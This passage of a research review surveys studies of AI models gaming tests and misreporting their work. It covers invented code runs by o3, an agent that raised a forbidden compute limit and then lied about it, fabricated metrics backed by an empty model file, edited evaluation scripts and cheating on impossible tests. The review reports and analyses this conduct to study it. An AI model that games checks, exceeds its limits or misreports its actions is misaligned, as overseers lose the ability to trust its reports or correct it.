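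An agent can also pick up a hack that another model learned in training. Hu and colleagues showed other models five passing solutions that a hacking model had written for different tasks. When the solutions came from the trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Claude Opus 4.7 used a confirmed hack in 73.6% of its own submissions, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.5. In a scaffold where agents share code, a fake result may therefore come from a different model than the one that wrote the paper. Claude Opus 4.7's tendency to copy the hacks may also come partly from its own post-training.

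### Rewards from human and model approval

Code can fool a program that runs tests, and a convincing answer can fool a person or model that reads it. The best-known evidence is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which studied two models with about seven billion parameters. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model usually learns to predict people's judgments and then supplies the reward.

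One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models, one based on people's judgments of such arguments and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the other model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. These tests stood in for human approval because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

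The researchers then gave 35 people up to three minutes to judge each answer and ten computing students up to ten minutes to judge each program. They sampled 250 questions from each dataset.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
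| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Evaluators spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors.

In a further run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for true correctness. That model became more accurate, and when it was wrong, it misled people far less often. Much of the effect therefore came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning as such.

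The models had also fabricated evidence before this training, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. Afterwards it was more convincing. For example, one answer about academic publishing supported the wrong choice with invented statistics. This resembles the sequence in the toy model, in which confabulation comes first and training strengthens the versions that work. But these were small models from 2023, and their evaluators had only a few minutes and no experiment logs to check.

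Invented references are another form of fabricated evidence. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked twelve open-weight checkpoints, including base models and later stages of post-training, 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in the base models and 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the original three base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points.

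A reward model that scored only surface features of citations rated the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. Such a reward could therefore encourage fabrication. But the experiment didn't vary the reward used in training. It also failed to confirm one of Naboulsi's main predictions, that if reward hacking were the cause, post-training would raise fabrication most where fabrication was most tempting. The models might instead have invented sources because post-training had taught them to follow the instruction to provide some. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven.

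### Overexcited write-ups

Some researchers have attributed exaggeration in agents' papers to approval-based training. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe four attempts to take a machine-learning idea from hypothesis to paper. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and evaluation, and Claude Code for experiments and writing. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper that the Agents4Science conference accepted.

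The agents repeatedly declared success despite obvious failures in the results. In drafts, Claude Code called its work the first ever in a field or claimed "seminal contributions", regardless of the experimental results. Even the accepted paper needed a round of editing with a person to tone down its claims. Trehan and Chopra believe this probably comes from training on human feedback, which biases models towards optimistic interpretations by rewarding them for being agreeable and helpful.

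They didn't compare models with different training, so this remains a conjecture. They also point to the summary files from the experiment stage. The agents that judged the results relied on these instead of the raw logs, so an optimistic summary could carry through to the paper. The exaggerated language could also be imitation of published papers, which often claim to be first. The study covered only four ideas and didn't count exaggerations systematically, so it can't show how often they occur.

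Later agents behaved differently in the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, where they dropped their more marketable claims. Seven of eleven survey respondents had expected beforehand that the agent would select favorable results or analyses. Two projects can't rule out a general bias towards optimism, but they show that models trained partly on approval don't always act on such a bias.

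### From coding tasks to papers

These experiments show that rewards can teach models to game tests and to make wrong answers more persuasive. Whether agents show the same habits when writing papers depends on how far those habits carry over to new tasks, and the results so far are uneven. Training gpt-oss-20b with gameable tests greatly increased hacking on short programming tasks but had only a slight effect on bugs in real projects and on single-turn writing tasks.

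Naboulsi describes a 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained a model on 80 environments they knew were vulnerable to reward hacking. The model then misbehaved in situations far from those environments, yet it appeared as aligned as before in a standard behavioral audit. Because the researchers chose the environments for their flaws, the result shows that such training can have this effect, but not that ordinary training usually does.

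A direct test would be to train research agents on the scores their papers receive, vary how well the scorer can check the work, and compare the papers with the logs. No published study appears to do this. The closest is *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), which trains an agent to reproduce figures from published papers. A judge model, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, scores each attempt on how well the figure matches the original, whether the result supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether the agent acted with integrity.

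Several parts of this design weaken the pressure to misreport. The agent can't see the scoring rubric, and the judge scores each attempt three times. The judge also assigns credit to each step. Unlike the simple update described earlier, this lets training give little credit to a false report within an otherwise successful attempt, if the judge detects the falsehood.

The integrity score alone wouldn't guarantee honesty. If a judge added five equally weighted scores, an agent could lose every point for integrity and still raise its total by fabricating a result that gained more points on the other four. Whether fabrication raised the agent's total on average would depend on the weights and on how often the judge caught it, as in the toy model.

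Rewards can also target unsupported statements. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes two models trained to write peer reviews and replies to reviewers, with a reward that discourages citations not found in their search logs. The models learned the required format and how to use the search tool within about 100 training steps, but the quality and factual grounding of their text kept improving until about step 800. If research agents learn in the same order, developers who stop training once the papers look right may stop before the claims match the record.

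## Reasoning models that claim to have run code

"We ran three seeds" in a paper and "I ran this code" in a chatbot's answer are both claims about what the writer did. The chatbot is easier to study because investigators can take away its tools. Without them it cannot run code, so any claim that it did is false, and investigators can show this without searching thousands of result files.

### Code on an imaginary laptop

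In April 2025, the AI research organization Transluce published a study of a pre-release version of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and OpenAI trains its own to do this with large-scale reinforcement learning. Transluce collected more than 1,000 conversations in which o3 had no tool for running code. In 71 of them, o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

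In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a prime number. The model gave a number that it said it had found with a program, but the number was not prime. When the user pointed this out, o3 attributed the error to a mistake in copying the result and did not withdraw its claim about the program.

The 71 conversations cover only one kind of story, and the researchers were deliberately looking for such behavior, so they don't measure how often o3 makes false claims. Transluce found that two other OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, also made false claims about running code. The reasoning models as a group did so more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer without a long chain of thought.

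### Six possible causes

Transluce's researchers proposed several causes. The first four in the table could affect any language model, while the last two concern how OpenAI trains and runs its reasoning models.

| Proposed cause | How it could produce the claim | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation left over from pretraining | People who write about code have usually run it | Base models make such claims too, and reasoning models are no worse |
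| Approval from raters who can't check | An answer that mentions a test looks more reliable | Claims become more common with approval training, unless raters see the tool record |
| Agreeing with the user | "What did you get when you ran it?" implies that a run took place | Neutral questions produce fewer claims |
| A change of setting | The model practiced with a code tool and then lost it | Practice on tasks with missing tools reduces the claims |
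| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | The check covers the answer, not the account of how the model got it | Claims become more common as this training continues |
| Discarded reasoning | The software deletes the chain of thought before the user's next message | False accounts appear mainly in follow-up answers, and keeping the reasoning reduces them |

Outcome-based reinforcement learning could explain why the reasoning models were worse, which confabulation from pretraining can't explain on its own. This training leaves false accounts unpunished, and it may also reward a model for imagining a program's output line by line if that helps it reach the right answer. The model might then describe the imagined run as a real one.

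Discarded reasoning could explain part of the exchange about the prime number. When the user asked what had gone wrong, o3's context contained its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it, so its account of what it had done had to be a guess. A writing agent that receives only a summary of the experiments is in a similar position. But o3 didn't need its old reasoning to determine that it had no laptop, and discarded reasoning can't explain a false claim in a first answer.

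### Playing a human expert

Another explanation is that o3 was confabulating, filling in details about the speaker as well as about the work. A chat model continues a transcript between a user and an assistant character, and it has learned how experts talk mostly from human experts, who own laptops. In one example, o3 wrote that it had spent a weekend reading documents that it had processed in 36 seconds. No user would believe this, and believing it would not make a user happier with the answer, but a human expert could truthfully have written the same thing.

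The main objection is that the claim may have been useful during training. If another model graded o3's answers and gave credit for signs of effort, "I spent a weekend on this" could have earned reward even though no person would believe it. The habit could then have persisted in conversations where it did not help. Whether this happened depends on how OpenAI graded the answers.

The weekend claim fits the role-play reading best. The laptop claims could fit either reading, since they are absurd coming from a chatbot but also make an answer look tested. Blaming a copying error in the prime-number exchange is something a human programmer might do, but it also protected the answer's credibility.

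Users reported similar cases after o3's release, and Zvi Mowshowitz collected some of them in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. In one, the model claimed to have made several phone calls within eight seconds to confirm details about a café's oatmeal. In another, it cited private chats and in-person conversations as sources for a statement about scholarships. Both claims are implausible, but they make the answers look better supported.

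One user also reported that o3's reasoning on a hard puzzle included a statement that it should fabricate an answer to satisfy the user. Neither confusion nor role-play explains this well, though it is a single report.

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) describes a clearer case of deception, from tests by the evaluation company Apollo Research. An agent had 100 computing credits, too few for an urgent training job, and instructions not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500. When an administrator asked about the unusual usage, the agent said it had stayed within the original limit and made up another explanation for the experiment's success. The model had taken a real action and had a reason to hide it. But Apollo's tests give the model a goal and strongly push it to pursue that goal, so the case shows that the model can deceive but can't be used to estimate how often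 it does.

### Inventing tools after reasoning training

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained their own models to find out whether reasoning training causes such claims. They measured a closely related falsehood, inventing a tool. Each of their requests needed one of 296 tools. In one test, the model had no tools, and the request named one to use, such as a tool for looking up restaurant addresses. In the other, the model had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The honest response in both tests was to say that the right tool was missing. The researchers used a judge model to count how often the model instead invented a tool, often with made-up output, or tried to use the irrelevant one.

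The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks that required tools, using the group-based reinforcement learning described earlier. One version had to write out its reasoning before acting, and the other did not.

| Training | Hallucination with no tool | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool | Reward on held-out training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
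| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

A loss of skill doesn't explain the increase. The version trained with reasoning followed instructions almost as well as before, and its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step, rather than reinforcement learning in general, is most closely associated with the increase. But the version with reasoning also gained about four times as much reward, so training may have changed its behavior more. Comparing the two versions at the same level of reward would help separate these explanations.

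Another of their experiments shows that reasoning can increase hallucination without any change in the weights. Qwen3-8B has a reasoning mode that users can switch on and off. Switching it on raised the hallucination rate from 4.1% to 5.4% with no tool and from 36.2% to 56.8% with an irrelevant tool.

Hallucination also rose when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only on math problems, which involved no tools, so a learned habit of calling tools can't fully explain the increase. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that the math reward trained the model to always produce an answer because declining earned nothing. This fits the optimization explanation, but Ravikumar did not test it by rewarding the model for declining.

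Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the version trained with reasoning. Telling it not to use tools it didn't have lowered the no-tool rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Preference training, in which the preferred response stated that the tool was missing, lowered the rate to 55.8%, still well above its level before reinforcement learning. It also reduced the model's reward on the tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. The researchers see this as a trade-off between reliability and capability, but they tested only these two remedies on one small model.

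### Remembering facts is a different problem

Other studies of reasoning training measure how well models answer factual questions, and their results conflict. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve reasoning models with related models that had no reasoning training, using two sets of trivia questions, SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA. The table gives the range of changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

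| Reasoning training | Pairs of models | Change on SimpleQA | Change on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Imitation only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

Accuracy improved in every pair that had both kinds of training and mostly fell in the others. But the groups contain different models from different developers, so the type of training may not be the only cause.

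Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found more hallucination after reasoning training in all six pairs of models they tested. In four of these pairs, the reasoning model had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. But Li and Ng also compared DeepSeek-R1 itself with DeepSeek-V3, and they reached the opposite conclusion from Yao and colleagues, who compared the same two models.

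The choice of test may explain the disagreement. Yao and colleagues asked models to recall facts, which may be easier with time to think. In one of their tests, Li and Ng asked models which of two given answers was correct. They inspected 200 questions from this test that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and found that most of R1's errors came from faulty reasoning steps.

Scoring by accuracy also gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, OpenAI reported that o1 answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 16%, while o3 answered 59% correctly and hallucinated on 33%. If both figures are shares of all questions, o1 gave neither kind of answer on 37% of them and o3 on only 8%, so o3 declined much less often. The share of answers that were wrong also rose, from about 25% for o1 to 36% for o3, so answering more questions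 explains only part of the extra errors. Ravikumar cites a similar result from a benchmark of unanswerable questions and other cases where a model should decline, where reasoning training made models 24% worse at declining on average, although this covers only two pairs of models.

Even a good measure of factual recall poorly predicts whether a model will report its own actions truthfully. A model that never learned a person's birthday can't work it out, but a model that ran no code has the evidence in its context, which lists the available tools and anything they returned. Outcome-based training penalizes only wrong answers, so it could also make a model more accurate about facts while making its reports about itself less honest.

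Results on honesty support this distinction. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 is more accurate overall than Claude Opus 4.8 but hallucinates factual claims slightly more. It also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

Yao and colleagues examined one behavior that is closer to misreporting in papers, the "think-answer mismatch", in which the final answer doesn't match the reasoning before it. They found this more often in models trained with reinforcement learning alone, and suggest that such models learn the form of reasoning without learning to connect it to the answer.

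### What developers measured in 2026

Developers now test directly for false claims by models about their own work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that checks final reports on coding tasks for false statements about completed actions, access to tools, verification, and work supposedly continuing in the background. In another test, the search tool is unavailable, and the model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this.

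OpenAI's system card also includes results from Apollo Research, which gave the models a simulated research task that required labeling data. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, compared with 17 of 10,000 for Astra. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 further runs in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction.

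Anthropic has reported large improvements too. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, gives the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work as 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, reports that when older models were asked for something they couldn't do, they often wrote out invented tool calls and results, as if a program had run. Claude Mythos Preview instead said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

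| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading final reports on coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 4 times Astra's rate | GPT-6 Astra |
| Failure to admit that search was unavailable | GPT-5.6 Sol: 10 times Astra's rate | GPT-6 Astra |
| Runs with falsified data labels | GPT-5.6 Sol: 36% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.17% |
| Dishonest summaries of coding work | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Claude Fable 5: 4.6% |
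| Hallucination when the model lacked a capability | Claude Opus 4.6: 74.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 15.2% |

These rates come from tests designed to provoke failures, so they don't show how often the models mislead users in practice. OpenAI also left out the instructions it normally gives its models to prevent such deception. In a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, OpenAI's monitor flagged lower-severity misbehavior in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives overclaiming success as an example of low-severity misbehavior, but the flags cover much more than false reports. It says flags for deception and concealed uncertainty became less common.

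A lack of skill is unlikely to explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in the search test. The model only had to mention that the tool was unavailable, which is much easier than the coding it does well. Astra's improvement therefore probably reflects changes in training more than greater skill, but it doesn't show whether Sol's omission came from outcome-based rewards or another part of its training.

### What reduced the false claims

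OpenAI says it changed Astra's training at several stages, from the pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. The training penalized cheating wherever it occurred and taught the model to apply OpenAI's rules for model behavior to realistic situations. OpenAI doesn't report results for versions with only some of these changes, so it is unclear which changes made the difference.

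Smaller experiments provide some evidence about individual methods. Anthropic's alignment researchers compared ways to stop models from saying things they believe to be false. Instructions that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception worked best. Li and Ng added a second reward to the usual one for a correct final answer. A verifier compared each sentence of the model's reasoning with reference texts and gave it 1 point if the texts supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 otherwise. The models hallucinated less and became better at math. This counts against the idea that making a model more honest must make it less skilled, although the reward covered claims about the world and not about the model's own actions.

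Apollo, however, doesn't regard the low rates of misbehavior in its tests as substantial evidence that Astra is well aligned, because the model's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. OpenAI adds that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehavior. Evidence like the o3 reasoning that proposed fabricating an answer may therefore become harder to find.

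Published rates can also change. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed the hallucination rates in its launch announcement on the day of Astra's release. Astra's rate fell from 4.2% to 2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. Sol's rate was therefore about three times Astra's before the change and almost five times after it. OpenAI said the corrections were meant to give its best estimate of the models' performance.

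Progress has not been steady either. On requests for missing capabilities, Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinated more often than Claude Opus 4.5 (74.0% vs. 64.9%). Anthropic also describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models, because it more often follows instructions to lie. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's account of failures in 886 sessions of everyday work by its staff. In these sessions, Mythos 5 sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

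### From chat to papers

Unlike o3's claims about an imaginary laptop, a false "we ran three seeds" is believable and makes a result look stronger. The two strongest arguments for reading o3's claims as role-play, that nobody would believe them and that they bring no advantage, therefore don't apply. Jr. AI Scientist's invented seeds could still have come from imitating published papers, or from a habit learned from reward.

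A model that rarely misreports its coding work can still write papers that contain false claims. In *Into the Unknown*, nine of Claude Fable 5's 15 papers (60%) contained false claims of completed work, although only 4.6% of its coding summaries were dishonest. The tasks and judges differed, but a paper also contains many statements about what its author did. If each of 20 such statements had an independent 4.6% chance of being false, about 61% of papers would contain at least one false statement (1 − 0.954²⁰ ≈ 0.61). The close match with the observed 60% is partly luck, because the number 20 is an assumption and errors in the same paper are unlikely to be independent.

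GPT-6 Astra made such a claim in one of its 15 papers and GPT-5.6 Sol in four of its 15. OpenAI's test of coding reports found the same one-to-four ratio between the two models. With so few papers, the exact match could be chance, but Astra had the lower rate in both tests.

Research agents also have tools that o3 lacked in Transluce's conversations. An agent that claims to have run three seeds could usually have run them, and a log normally records the commands it issued. A training reward could therefore be based on checking the agent's statements against the log, as Li and Ng's verifier checked statements against reference texts, with credit for statements the log supports and a penalty for those it contradicts.

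## Reward hacking in coding agents

Most statements in a paper are never checked automatically, but code is, because a program can run it and compare the result with the correct one. Investigators can also tell gaming from ordinary failure by adding a second, protected check, as Hu and colleagues did.

Research agents are coding agents that also write, so habits learned from coding tasks could affect both their experiments and their papers. The training experiments described earlier deliberately produced such habits in small models. Several benchmarks now measure how often released models game checks, and two of them compare models that share a base model but differ in post-training.

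### Thirteen models with shortcuts in reach

Kunvar Thaman built the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* to measure how often agents take shortcuts when an honest solution exists. Its main tasks fall into four families, each with six steps:

- **Data pipeline:** clean event logs, train a model on them and evaluate it on hidden data.
- **Log forensics:** find an unusual period in a service log, trace its cause and write a script that fixes the problem.
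- **Performance optimization:** make a program faster without changing its results.
- **Multi-file reconstruction:** rebuild a dataset from fragments and repair it.

The agent has a command line, Python and 15 minutes per task. Its instructions are to complete the task, and they don't mention cheating or monitoring. A grader that the agent can't access recomputes the correct result. Separately, a detector with fixed rules searches the log of commands and file accesses for six kinds of exploit. A run can therefore be both correct and exploitative, for example if the agent copies the right answer from a grading file.

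| Exploit | What the agent does | Closest counterpart in a paper |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Takes the answer from files near the task | Using test data during development |
| Tampering | Changes the code or settings that measure the result | Changing a metric without saying so |
| Sequence manipulation | Skips required steps and forges their output | Reporting an experiment that never ran |
| Proxy gaming | Satisfies a shallow check on the output | Filling a results table so that it looks complete |
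| Special-casing | Fits the visible tests instead of the general problem | Choosing a method by its test score |
| Denial of evaluation | Disrupts the grading to avoid a bad score | Leaving out an unfavorable run |

Sequence manipulation made up 31% of the exploits and leakage 24%. Thaman reviewed 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits. But with only 50 unflagged runs checked, the rules could still miss exploits in up to 6% of unflagged runs, which is more than the measured exploit rate of most of the models.

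Each model attempted ten instances of every family, plus 35 chains of up to seven linked tasks. Thaman scored each step of an instance separately, which gives about 275 observations per model.

### The DeepSeek siblings

DeepSeek-V3 exploited the task in 0.6% of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%, or roughly 2 and 38 of the 275 observations. Both were built from the same base model, but V3 was then trained mainly to imitate good answers, while R1-Zero was trained directly with reinforcement learning. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.1–2.6% and 10.0–18.5%, are far apart, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. R1-Zero also completed 81.2% of the tasks correctly, compared with 77.8% for V3, so it is not the weaker model.

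But the two differ in more than the reward. R1-Zero also had no imitation stage, and some of its exploits may come from that rather than from anything it learned through reinforcement learning.

Thaman also reports a gap in each of the four families, with rates of 0.4–0.8% for V3 and 12.1–15.8% for R1-Zero. V3's rates are hard to interpret because they can't be simple shares of the stated number of runs. With about 70 observations per family, a single exploit would put the rate above 1%.

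Pairs of models from other developers point the same way:

| Developer | Less focused on reasoning training | More focused on reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3: 0.6% | R1-Zero: 13.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 0.9% | o1: 6.8%; o3-mini: 7.1%; o4-mini: 8.4%; o3: 11.8% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 4.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 0.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 3.9% |

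These pairs are weaker evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro is more capable than Flash, so the two models differ in capability as well as training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the difference between them could equally reflect Anthropic getting better at preventing exploits. Anthropic also used reinforcement learning on Sonnet 4.5, as part of a broader program of safety training, and the model still had no recorded exploits.

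Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make a model prone to exploits, and neither does skill. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had similar success rates of 88.5% and 87.9%, but Opus 4.5's exploit rate was zero and o3's was 11.8%.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) suggests a smaller effect. It tested four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Exploit rates rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170% relative to the earlier rate. The rate rose by 56% from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, a relative of R1-Zero that also had imitation training. In Thaman's tests, R1-Zero's rate was 23 times V3's. The imitation stage may account for some of the difference, though the two studies also used different tasks.

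The 32% increase came from comparing two versions of Olmo 3. The earlier version had already been trained to imitate the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning, so it may have picked up some of their habits. Differences in skill also complicate the comparison, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them.

### Invented metrics and an empty model file

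One run in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* is the closest documented link between a coding exploit and an inflated paper. R1-Zero had to prepare a dataset, train a classifier and report the classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are right), recall (the share of actual positives it finds) and F1 (a combination of the two).

The agent read the script that would check its submission. The script tested only whether the three scores were numbers and whether a model file existed. The agent made up plausible scores based on how common each class was in the data, and attached an empty file in place of the model. The submission passed the visible check, but the grader exposed the made-up scores by recomputing them on hidden data.

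In a paper, this would be fabrication. Confabulation is a poor explanation because the agent looked up what the check covered before inventing the scores. The empty file is even harder to explain as a plausible guess, since its only use was to pass the check.

According to Thaman, the agent's reasoning described the decision as prioritizing a valid submission when time was short. An appendix lists the invented scores as 0.847, 0.812 and 0.829. The third is the F1 that the other two imply, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't have exposed them. However, the appendix describes its excerpts as reconstructions of recurring patterns, so they aren't reliable evidence of the model's exact words or numbers.

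Models that show their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, often by saying that the shortcut was more efficient. These agents used the exploits deliberately, but they may not have regarded them as cheating.

### Harder tasks and fewer loopholes

Each task in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also has a harder version, with more data, tighter limits and more distractions. The shortcuts are as easy as before, but a typical honest solution takes 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models:

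| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

For the models that started near zero, the individual increases are too small to be statistically significant. But if difficulty had no effect, 13 increases out of 13 would be very unlikely.

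Ability and incentive therefore seem to interact. A model that can easily do the work gains little from a shortcut, as in the toy model of training, where gaming helped only when honest work seldom passed. Yet difficulty can't explain the whole gap between V3 and R1-Zero, because V3 exploited the harder tasks less often than R1-Zero exploited the standard ones.

Thaman also found more exploits in longer chains, with a jump at five tasks. The fifth task is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, so the agent can no longer confirm that its work is right. A research project has many such steps. But the evidence for the jump is weak, because the average exploit rate at five tasks was 8.1%, or only about five of the 65 chains.

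Thaman closed the loopholes by moving grading files out of reach, randomizing intermediate outputs, verifying each step and protecting the grader. Together these measures cut the average exploit rate by 87.7%, from 6.5% to 0.8%. No single measure cut it by more than 41.5%.

Task success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%, which suggests that agents could often do the work honestly once the shortcut was gone. The inference is limited, though, because some exploits, including the invented scores, had failed the hidden grading and so never counted as successes.

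### Tests that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) examined whether exploitation rises with capability. They altered the tests in two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench (bugs from real software projects) and LiveCodeBench (short programming problems), so that the tests contradicted the task descriptions. They told the agent to follow the description and to stop if it found a faulty test, so any pass counted as cheating.

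GPT-5, the most capable of the eight models, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong and 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with two contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks in which one expected value was wrong.

More capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer models were also better programmers, so a loss of skill does not easily explain why they cheated less. Capability seems to make exploits possible without determining whether a model uses them.

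Cheating in *ImpossibleBench* was more common on tasks that had been easy in the original benchmark, while Thaman found more cheating on harder tasks. These results are compatible. Honest work can't pass any task in *ImpossibleBench*, so a harder task mainly makes it harder to work out how to cheat. Thaman's harder tasks take more effort to solve honestly but are just as easy to cheat on.

GPT-5's cheating rate on LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests fell from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with strict ones. Some of the 92% may be obedience, because the loosest instructions told the model to pass all the tests.

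Zhong and colleagues also let agents end a task by asking for human help. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. To use the option so often, GPT-5 must usually have been able to recognize that something was wrong. An agent has no comparable option in a research scaffold that accepts only a finished paper.

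### Machine-learning tasks

Machine-learning engineering is closer to what research agents do. In June 2025, the evaluation organization METR reported that recent models, especially o3, often exploited the scoring on RE-Bench, its set of research-engineering tasks. In one task, an agent has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model while keeping the final weights almost the same. The agent can cheat by copying the reference weights instead of training the model.

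*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a LessWrong post, reports that METR found exploits in almost all of o3's attempts at a task that involves speeding up training. The post's own repeat of the test found exploits in all ten runs. Telling o3 that it could not copy the weights made no difference, but warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the exploits to three runs in ten. In the other seven, o3 tried real ways to speed up the training, so a lack of honest ideas does not explain its cheating. These results rely on an AI judge that was tested on only a few examples.

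Milder requests may not reduce reward hacking at all. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports an exploit rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% with a prompt that asked for methods the task's designer probably intended. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution in *EvalSafetyGap* that METR's cases are examples from particular tasks and scaffolds, not estimates of how common the behavior is.

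Some agents change the scoring code. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) had agents improve models for credit risk, image classification and sentiment analysis in a workspace that contained the evaluation script. The agents modified the evaluation in half of the episodes. When the researchers computed the final score from a protected copy, none of these changes affected it. The agents never tried to read the test data during training.

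Atinafu and Cohen's study provides little evidence about current research agents. It used two small chat models from 2024, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B. Both had an attempt rate of exactly 50% across two agent designs, which is what would happen if one design always edited the evaluation script and the other never did. The study also counted any edit to that script as an attempt, whatever its purpose. If small models from 2024 edit evaluation scripts, such edits alone aren't evidence that a model was trained like o3.

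*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer agents on prediction tasks with a shortcut in the data. In one task, rows from the same source appeared in both the training data and the public test set. An agent could score well on the public test set by looking up each source's earlier values, but this was useless on a hidden test set with new sources. An ordinary paper could have the same problem if it reported a correct test score but falsely claimed that the method works on new data.

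AI judges classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest at 76.1%. The overall rate is probably too high as a measure of cheating, because the judges also counted, as instructed, ordinary optimization that happened to settle on the shortcut, and because looking up a source's earlier values is sensible if future data will come from the same sources. The 54.0% rate in runs whose instructions explicitly warned against such shortcuts is more informative, because those agents had less reason to think the shortcut was acceptable.

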